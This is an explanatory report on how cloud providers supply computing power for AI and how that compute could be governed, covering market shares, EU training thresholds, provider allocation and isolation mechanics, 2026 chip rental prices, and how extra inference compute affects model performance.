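# Cloud computing as a source of computing power for AI systems, and how it can be governed

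## What cloud computing is and why computing power is a point of regulation

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network from a pool of machines that someone else owns and runs. The customer may be a shop that needs a web server or an AI company that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips for several months. AI companies routinely rent on that scale, and two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. People who work on AI policy call computing power for AI "compute". They call a company that supplies it, to customers or to its own AI teams, a "compute provider" or "provider". Because so much AI development happens on providers' machines, researchers and governments have come to see providers as a place to apply rules on AI.

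### The NIST definition and the three service models

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics. Customers can get computing resources on demand without dealing with anyone at the provider. They reach those resources over a network, from ordinary devices. The provider pools its machines and moves capacity among customers as demand changes, so customers generally do not know exactly where a job runs, though some services let them choose a country or data centre. Capacity is elastic, meaning that customers can add and release it quickly, sometimes automatically, and the supply often looks unlimited to them. Finally, the provider meters use, typically to charge for it.

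Self-service and elasticity make cloud computing harder to regulate, because a customer can gather a great deal of compute before any employee of the provider has looked at the account. Metering helps regulators because it leaves a record of the use.

Mell and Grance also separate three service models by how much the customer controls. With Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and runs any software on them, including the operating system. The rented unit is often a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. With Platform as a Service, customers deploy their own applications using languages and tools that the provider supports, and the provider runs the operating system. Some platforms sell serverless functions, pieces of code that the provider runs only when they are called. With Software as a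 Service, the customer uses a finished application. This category includes ready-made AI models, where the customer sends a question and receives an answer but doesn't control which chips the model runs on.

Most proposals for regulating providers concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), because customers training large models need the freedom to run custom code on many chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) includes platform services only where they offer similar freedom, and excludes ready-made models. It uses the term "compute provider" rather than "cloud provider" because the former also covers companies such as Meta, which has supplied computing power mainly to itself.

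### Chips, operations, training and inference

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Modern AI consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each multiplication or addition of two numbers with a decimal point is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure a job by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. To compare fleets of different chips, the research institute Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. The conversion uses peak speed at 8-bit precision, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Peak speed is a rough guide, because a chip's usefulness also depends on the job.

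A model learns from data during training, and developers then run the trained model to produce outputs, which is called inference. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a large training run occupies thousands of accelerators at once, while a single copy of the trained model may need only a few dozen. But popular models run in many copies, so inference can use more computing power in total than training. Google estimated that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI dividing its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A rule that covers only the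 final training run would therefore miss much of what a leading developer does with its chips.

### Who owns the machines and who rents them

Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). About a third of that spending was for AI-specific services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the market, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. These companies are hyperscalers, operators of very large fleets of data centres. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each.

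A group of smaller, younger companies known as neoclouds specialises in renting out AI accelerators. CoreWeave, with 2% of the market, is the largest; others include Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale. Resellers buy capacity from an owner and sell it on, which matters for oversight because the owner of the machines may know the reseller but not the final user.

Concentration can be measured by who owns the chips as well as by sales. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of that compute is not rented out, because Google and Meta use a large part of it themselves.

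Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams get most of their computing power from their parent companies' chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, mainly from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

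The distinction between cloud customers and providers has also become less clear. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in 2026, now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google and has about 3% of the cloud market. Synergy also counts Anthropic as a provider, with 2% of the market, because of its platform business.

### The case for regulating compute

People build AI systems by combining three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and give four reasons.

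Large computing clusters are detectable because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that can supply that much power needs permits and a grid connection. Detection is of limited help to regulators, though, because an inspector who has found a data centre still does not know what runs inside it. Only the operator can supply that information, which raises privacy concerns.

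Compute is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by disconnecting the power or the network. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm or a trained model, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, but failed.

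Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and using their published speeds and memory sizes, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

Last, the supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator. Nvidia's share of all AI compute is smaller, because some companies also use other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPU chips.

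Governments regulate harmful uses of most products, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to do the same for AI, but doubt that this would be enough against the gravest risks. A trained model can be stolen and run on comparatively little hardware, and a single use, such as designing a pathogen, could do harm far beyond the place where it happened. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it requires much more hardware.

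They acknowledge several weaknesses in the approach. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some narrow models are dangerous but need little compute. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and control over compute can concentrate power in whoever exercises it. Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing, and they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

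### Training-compute thresholds

To exempt small users, a regulator needs a dividing line, such as a training-compute threshold. This is the number of operations used to train a model above which a legal duty or presumption begins.

The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text in force on 27 July 2026, gives it as 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the Act therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts the main training run, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total. It describes training compute as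 only "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities.

The United States set a higher threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a real training job achieves 40% of that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. OpenAI's entire fleet, as estimated for late 2025, would need about four hours if it could all work on one job.

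Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly because the compute used to train notable AI models has grown so fast, doubling about every six months between 2010 and 2023, or tenfold in about twenty months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold. Raising it would keep the rule to a few developers, but would exempt models that were at the frontier when lawmakers set the threshold and that may be no less capable today.

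### Selling a chip and renting it out

A threshold is of little use unless someone counts the operations. Developers can count their own, but a regulator may want a second source, so it matters whether chips are sold or rented out.

A company that sells a chip can decide whether to sell it, but after delivery the buyer controls who uses it, and the seller ordinarily cannot measure that use. Export controls on chips rely on control at the point of sale. A cloud provider that rents out the same chip keeps possession of it, records the hours of use and can refuse to provide more. Heim and colleagues regard rental as a more flexible and precise point of control than the sale of hardware because a provider can restrict one customer or one job without affecting others.

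Once a training run has finished, the customer can download the model, and closing their account only cuts off future compute. To prevent a training run, a cloud provider has to recognise it while it is under way or ask questions before it starts.

### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they help prevent money laundering, or airlines when they check passengers and deny boarding. They describe four roles for providers and assess how far the technology available in 2024 could support each.

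| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and buildings against theft and attack | Adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers also do their part; inadequate against well-resourced, persistent ones |
| Record keeper | Collects and keeps high-level information on customers and their use of compute | High; providers already do this for billing and operations |
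| Verifier | Checks who customers are, what type of job they run and how much compute it takes | Likely for identity and for large training or inference jobs; impossible for details of code or data unless the provider can see them |
| Enforcer | Limits or refuses compute to customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts; impossible for a particular model unless the provider can see code or data |

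Verification takes more work than record keeping. A record keeper stores usage data and may never look at it unless an accident or a warrant gives a reason to. A verifier checks the data against the customer's claims, for instance that it used a block of chip-hours for several small models rather than one large one. Neither role requires the provider to give the state all its data. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most information private, release it when existing law requires, and report routinely only in cases such as very large training runs.

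They also distinguish verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer based on police intelligence, without having detected anything itself, and a violation it does detect might lead to a fine rather than a loss of service.

The scheme is easiest to picture when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Heim and colleagues want it to cover internal use as well, so that a technology company cannot avoid the scheme by declaring that its AI team is not a customer. Such a company would be verifying itself, and a regulator would need another way to check its records. The 2026 market adds a different conflict of interest, because SpaceX provides computing power to Anthropic and Google and would therefore hold enforcement powers over two of its competitors.

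## How a provider allocates computing power on demand

A customer can usually get a machine from a large provider without speaking to anyone. A program sends a request, the provider's software checks it, and a machine starts within seconds or minutes. Several parties can refuse the request during these checks, and each check leaves a record.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a program at an AI company requests one virtual machine with eight accelerators for an afternoon's experiment. The program signs the request with a secret key that belongs to the company's account. The provider checks the signature and logs the account, the time and the sender's network address. It refuses the request if the key is invalid or the account is suspended. The company can also block the request by cancelling the key.

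A valid key only identifies the user or program that sent the request. The provider's software then checks the sender's permissions, which an administrator at the company sets. The administrator might let a junior researcher start ordinary servers but not accelerators. The software allows or refuses the request based on these permissions and records the outcome in an audit log.

Next, the provider adds the eight accelerators to those the account is already using and compares the total with the account's quota. If the total exceeds the quota, the request fails and the company has to apply for an increase, which creates a separate record. New accounts often have very low accelerator quotas, so this application may be the first time an employee of the provider looks at the customer. The company can also set lower limits for its own teams or for AI agents.

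The scheduler, the software that matches requests to physical machines, now looks for a server with eight free accelerators in the region the customer chose and records which one it picks. The request fails if every suitable server is busy, but nobody vets the customer at this step.

The chosen server creates the virtual machine, loads the operating system that the customer specified and connects it to a network. The provider records the start time and the machine type. It could still refuse the request at this point, for instance if it recognises the software as malicious. After that, the customer's programs run inside the machine and the provider monitors the machine from outside.

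While the machine runs, the provider records the time for billing and measures how heavily the hardware is used. Heim and colleagues note that the provider cannot tell from these readings which training data a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider can stop the machine if the customer fails to pay or breaks the terms of service.

Either side can end an on-demand rental. The provider then clears the machine, returns the accelerators to the pool and closes the billing record. Files and logs on the machine disappear unless the customer has saved them elsewhere, so the provider's records may be the only remaining information about the job.

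*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar path inside AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for serverless functions. A front end authenticates the request, checks permissions and loads the function's stored details. A second service looks for an environment ready to run the function. If there is none, a placement service chooses a server for a new one, typically in less than 20 milliseconds. Lambda was already handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. At that rate, only software following rules written in advance can refuse a request.

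### Keeping customers apart

Providers save money by running many customers' jobs on the same physical machine, but they have to stop each job from reading or slowing down the others. A virtual machine does this by giving each customer a separate operating system, including its own kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A container holds an application and the files it needs, but shares one kernel with all the other containers on the machine. Containers use fewer resources and start faster because they don't each have to boot an operating system, but a flaw in the shared kernel could let one customer's code reach another's.

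Providers can reduce that risk by blocking some system calls, the commands through which programs use the kernel, but this tends to break ordinary software. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224.

Lambda originally used containers to separate one customer's functions from each other, and virtual machines to separate customers. Amazon's engineers found it hard to pack jobs efficiently onto virtual machines of fixed size, so they wrote Firecracker, a program that runs lightweight virtual machines. Each has its own kernel, but Firecracker leaves out most of the devices that a general-purpose virtual machine imitates. In the engineers' tests, Firecracker added about 3 megabytes of memory per machine, compared with 131 for QEMU, a widely used alternative. A Firecracker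 machine can start running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one server can create up to 150 machines per second. Amazon made these measurements of its own product, though it published the test scripts and data.

A serverless function is a way of selling computing power, and it needs one of these forms of isolation to run. Lambda functions, for example, run inside Firecracker virtual machines. The customer supplies code and chooses an event that triggers it, such as the arrival of a file, and the provider manages the servers. *Cloud Programming Simplified* (Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls a service serverless if it scales automatically and bills by use.

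The table compares the four options, using figures for Amazon's services in 2019 and 2020.

| | Isolation | Start-up time | Lifetime | Billing unit | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Own kernel | Seconds, plus time to load software | Until someone stops it | Time reserved, with a 60-second minimum | Machine type, hours, hardware load |
| Container | Kernel shared with other containers | Milliseconds | Until someone stops it | Usually the machines underneath | Only the machine underneath if the customer manages the containers; otherwise their settings too |
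| Lightweight virtual machine (Firecracker) | Own small kernel, few virtual devices | Under 125 milliseconds | At most 12 hours in Lambda | No separate price; part of other services | Load and health of each machine |
| Serverless function (Lambda) | Runs in a Firecracker machine | Almost none if an environment is ready; otherwise up to tens of seconds to load software | At most 15 minutes per run | Running time, in steps of 0.1 seconds | Stored code, memory limit, duration and errors of runs |

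A provider has more detailed records of a function than of a virtual machine. It stores the function's code and measures its runs, whereas a virtual machine rented for a month may produce only one start record, one stop record and a series of hardware readings. The provider can technically inspect the stored code, but its contracts or the law may not permit it to.

### Autoscaling and the shared pool

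Autoscaling means software adds machines when demand rises and releases them when it falls. On rented virtual machines, this is largely the customer's job. Jonas and colleagues list the steps: notice that the system needs more capacity, choose the type and number of servers, request them, wait, install the application, check for errors, and then send work to the new machines. Each new server goes through the same permission and quota checks as the first, even though software requested it.

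With serverless functions, the provider does all this and can reduce a customer's capacity to zero when there is no work, so the customer then pays nothing for computing. To respond quickly, Lambda keeps a small stock of machines that have already booted. The average stock it needs is the rate of requests for new machines multiplied by the time each machine takes to start (Little's law, from queueing theory). At eight new machines per second and 125 milliseconds each, that is one machine.

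The provider can offer such a service because its customers rarely need everything at once. Amazon deliberately promises Lambda customers more processor time and memory than its servers have, which Agache and colleagues call a statistical bet. They tested ratios of promised to physical capacity above 20, and Amazon has used ratios of up to 10 in practice. Relative to average use, the spare capacity a provider needs shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated jobs, so a service with a hundred times as many jobs needs about a tenth as much spare capacity per job.

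Pooling works only if the jobs are unrelated. Agache and colleagues warn that jobs from the same customer, and to some extent from the same industry, rise and fall together and so count as a single job for this purpose. A provider gains much less from pooling AI accelerators than from pooling web servers, because a training run keeps its chips busy day and night and most buyers of accelerators are in the same business.

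### A thousand machines for an hour

Elastic computing attracts customers mainly because it offers speed at little extra cost. A Georgia Tech technical report, *Cloud Computing*, gives the example of renting 1,000 servers for one hour with no monthly contract. The underlying idea appears in a 2009 paper on cloud computing from the University of California, Berkeley. Ten years later, Jonas and colleagues, also at Berkeley, listed the advantages that paper had identified, including seemingly infinite resources on demand, no up-front commitment and payment for short periods of use.

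Suppose a job needs W machine-hours of work and the customer can divide it evenly among n machines. If each machine takes s hours to start and then works for W/n hours, the job finishes after s + W/n hours. All n machines run for that long, so the bill is W + ns machine-hours. With W = 1,000 and a start-up time of five minutes, the results are as follows.

| Machines | Time to finish | Bill in machine-hours |
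|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 42 days | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10.1 hours | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 hours | 1,083 |
| 12,000 | 10 minutes | 2,000 |

Using a thousand machines instead of one cuts the wait from six weeks to 65 minutes and adds about 8% to the cost of the work. Finishing much faster adds far more. If the job needs W machine-hours of work and each machine takes s hours to start, a customer who wants it done in T hours has to pay for W × T/(T − s) machine-hours. When T is ten minutes, that is twice the cost of the work. The job can't finish in less than five minutes with any number of machines, because each machine takes that long to start.

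The calculation assumes that the job splits into equal, independent parts, that all the machines start together, and that none fails. It also assumes that the hourly price doesn't depend on how many machines the customer rents, that the quota and the pool are large enough, and that the provider charges for the exact time used. Jonas and colleagues recall that other autoscaling services still charged by the hour when Lambda introduced its much shorter billing unit. If a provider rounds 65 minutes up to two hours, the bill for 1,000 machines rises to 2,000 machine-hours.

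Real jobs vary in how well they divide. To expose the weaknesses of serverless functions, Jonas and colleagues reviewed research projects that used them to run demanding applications. Video encoding ran 60 times faster than on virtual machines and cost a sixth as much. Sorting 100 terabytes of data was only 1% faster and cost 15% more, while large matrix calculations took up to three times as long. Training machine-learning models was three to five times faster, but the total cost was up to seven times higher.

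Communication explains much of the difference. Tasks that share a virtual machine can combine their data before sending it to other machines, but tasks running as separate functions can't. If every task has to exchange data with every other, splitting each virtual machine into K functions multiplies the number of messages by K². Jonas and colleagues put K at between 10 and 100, which means 100 to 10,000 times as many messages. A thousand machines can therefore finish in an hour only if they exchange little data.

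### Interruptible and reserved capacity

Providers sell some spare capacity, called spot capacity, at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. It suits jobs that save their progress regularly. If a job in the example saves every ten minutes, an interrupted machine loses at most ten minutes of work, and its replacement takes five minutes to start. Spot capacity is much less attractive for a large training run, where the loss of one machine can hold up all the others.

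News reports on the chip market use "spot" more loosely, to mean the current price of short-term rental rather than of a long contract. A customer who pays that price may face no risk of interruption.

With reserved capacity, by contrast, the customer commits to a fixed amount of hardware for months or years and pays for it whether or not it is in use. The contract sets the quantity and location before any job runs. The customer's staff can then divide the cluster among their projects as they like, and the provider's quota has little further effect.

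### Where elasticity ends

The most elastic services were built for ordinary processors. Firecracker's developers removed support for graphics processors (GPUs) to keep the program small. Jonas and colleagues found that developers using serverless functions could choose a memory size and a time limit, but could not request a GPU. Some providers have since added accelerators to serverless products. Google's Cloud Run, for example, can attach a GPU to a container and release it when requests stop. Such services suit inference with models small enough to run on a few chips.

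Training a large model is harder to fit into a shared pool. The chips work on different parts of the calculation and repeatedly exchange results, so they need a very fast network and must all be available at the same time. A provider with 10,000 free accelerators scattered across its data centres can serve thousands of small customers but may be unable to offer one cluster of 10,000. AI companies therefore reserve clusters long before they need them.

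Cost alone would not force them to do so. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that renting an H100 cost $3.28 per hour on 7 September 2026. At that price, the 7 million chip-hours for a training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $23 million. A leading AI company can easily pay that, but it still has to find 10,000 connected chips that are free for the same month.

For most of 2026, even small numbers of accelerators were hard to get. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in the spring that CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025 and begun asking smaller customers for three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. Renting one of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips then cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than two months earlier. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she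 spent a lot of time looking for "any last-minute compute available".

The shortage also reached older chips. In September, the price of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was 22% higher than a month earlier. 정 links the rise to companies that couldn't get newer models. From January to the autumn, rental prices rose 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These price figures all come from one firm, Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power. They are good evidence of the market's direction, but weaker evidence of what large customers pay under private contracts.

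The market loosened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays some of its figures. An executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, and the head of another company had agreed leases of three to five years at prices up to 20% below the October average. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

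SpaceX reduced its quotes for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to a note by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). CafeF adds that the reduction did not apply to long contracts. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the prices that Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not see a price collapse. Even the lower quote is far above the $6.75 that Ornn reported for a B200 in September, so a single published price is a poor guide to this market.

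Early December brought more evidence against a general glut. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* cites a TechCrunch report that three price indices had stayed fairly stable, though most of their data came from neoclouds rather than the hyperscalers that dominate the market. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said on 28 November that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in high prices for large clusters, but the pattern is plausible, because idle chips scattered in small lots can ease a shortage for small customers without increasing the supply of large clusters.

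Contracts for frontier development are far larger than anything in the elastic market. CafeF reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Part of the arrangement covers around 50,000 H200 chips. SemiAnalysis expected that Anthropic might not renew that part after mid-2027, though neither company had confirmed this. SpaceX had already begun to offer that capacity to others at about $5 per chip-hour. Reserving capacity does not always commit a customer for years. NOWnews reports that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customer cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

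A provider therefore knows its largest customers before their jobs begin, because its staff have negotiated price, location and delivery with them. But it may know almost nothing about a customer who rents eight chips for an afternoon. Some AI companies have also started to rent out reserved capacity that they no longer need. At one trading event for GPU contracts, according to NOWnews, 59% of participants wanted to sell and only 23% wanted to buy. Through resale, a cluster first rented under a negotiated contract can end up with short-term customers whom the original provider has never met.

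## What rapid access to more computing power does for an AI system

A trained model's parameters (the numbers it learned during training) are fixed, but its performance also depends on how much compute it has while it runs. A customer can let the model reason for longer, run it many times on one problem and keep the best answer, or run many copies that each do part of a larger job. Researchers use the term "inference scaling" for the improvement from this extra compute. A customer who rents machines can start any of this within minutes, without further training.

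### Longer reasoning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for every active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in some large models are only a fraction of the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A task of ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-millionth of the EU's threshold for training compute.

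An AI agent uses tokens to plan, run commands, read the results and correct mistakes. Evaluators usually stop the agent once it has used a set budget of tokens, so a failure may only mean that the budget was too small. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave six models budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They also used software to summarise the older parts of long runs so that the models could keep going.

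The gains varied by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average success rate rose by about 12 percentage points when the token budget went from 1 million to 10 million, though the researchers used only twelve problems and the models differed widely. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, budgets above 16,000 tokens added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise or check its work.

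Returns diminish even where extra tokens help. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures four agent systems on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of producing the better result. Making repeated independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the larger batch is ten times as likely as the smaller one to contain the top result. The agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but later in that range each tenfold increase raised their scores by less than the one before. A customer with a fixed budget may then do better with several shorter sessions than with one long one.

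### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
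|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Separate attempts exchange no data, so 100 rented machines can make 100 attempts in little more time than one attempt takes.

The value of p in the formula must be the one for the particular problem, and an average over many problems can mislead. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58%. Some faults were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible, and repeated attempts help little with the nearly impossible ones.

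Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A program can do this for software by running tests, and for mathematics by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such a check helps by telling the models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further tries raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it.

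Where no checker exists, a common method is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. This works if each attempt is right more than half the time and the attempts err independently, but runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average vote over N attempts as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where p is the probability that an attempt is right and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes would have the same variance.

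*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Even a million attempts would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy does not fix this.

Using different models doesn't remove the problem either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges (models that assess answers) and found an average error correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models in general, and among models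 from the same developer. A customer who buys thousands of attempts at a question whose answers can't be reliably checked may therefore get only a handful of independent opinions.

A customer with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting ten short attempts as a success if any one of them was right. This assumes the customer can always identify a correct attempt.

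| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

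In the last three rows, models work with tools over many steps. Splitting the budget across several attempts helped only near the top of the range, because attempts that are too short make no progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long attempt.

### Many copies at once

Copies of a model can also work on different tasks, or on different parts of one job. To estimate how many copies a cluster can run, divide the operations it performs each second by the operations each copy needs:

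copies ≈ (FLOP per second × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. A thousand H100s have a peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second, so at 10% utilisation they deliver 10^17. A copy of an AI system with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 10^13 FLOP per second. The cluster can therefore run about 10,000 copies, or ten per chip. At the September 2026 price of $3.28 an hour for an H100, each copy costs about 33 cents an hour, or $1.82 per million tokens.

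The answer is only as good as the figure for utilisation. At 1%, the same cluster runs 1,000 copies.

The formula also ignores memory. The chips have to hold all the model's parameters, including the inactive ones, and each copy needs room for the text it is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of eight has 640. A model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. If the group runs 80 copies, each has less than 7 gigabytes for its text, which may be too little for an agent with a long history. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, would not fit on the eight chips.

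An AI system also reads faster than it writes. Chips process many tokens of a prompt together, but they generate each copy's answer one token at a time and have to fetch the model's parameters from memory at every step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models reading and writing separately to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates the number by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's models handle in a day by the tokens that a person "processes" in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The calculation published by Epoch AI gives about 7 million digital workers, while the article's abstract mentions tens of millions, which suggests how loose such estimates are. The article adds that these workers could do only a narrow set of tasks. Copies of a model are also less useful than the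 same number of people if the copies all fail at the same things.

### Separating the budget from the model

A high score may reflect a better model, a larger computing budget or both. An evaluator has to hold one fixed to measure the effect of the other.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied them, and Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of work. An answer counted only if a program accepted it as a proof or disproof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

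The difference of two solved conjectures to zero is small, but it was probably not due to luck. In repeated attempts, Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six tries and the other in all four.

The budget also affected the results. The evaluators first calculated Astra's spending using an older model's prices, so its failed attempts actually cost up to $572 each. In another over-budget attempt, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score.

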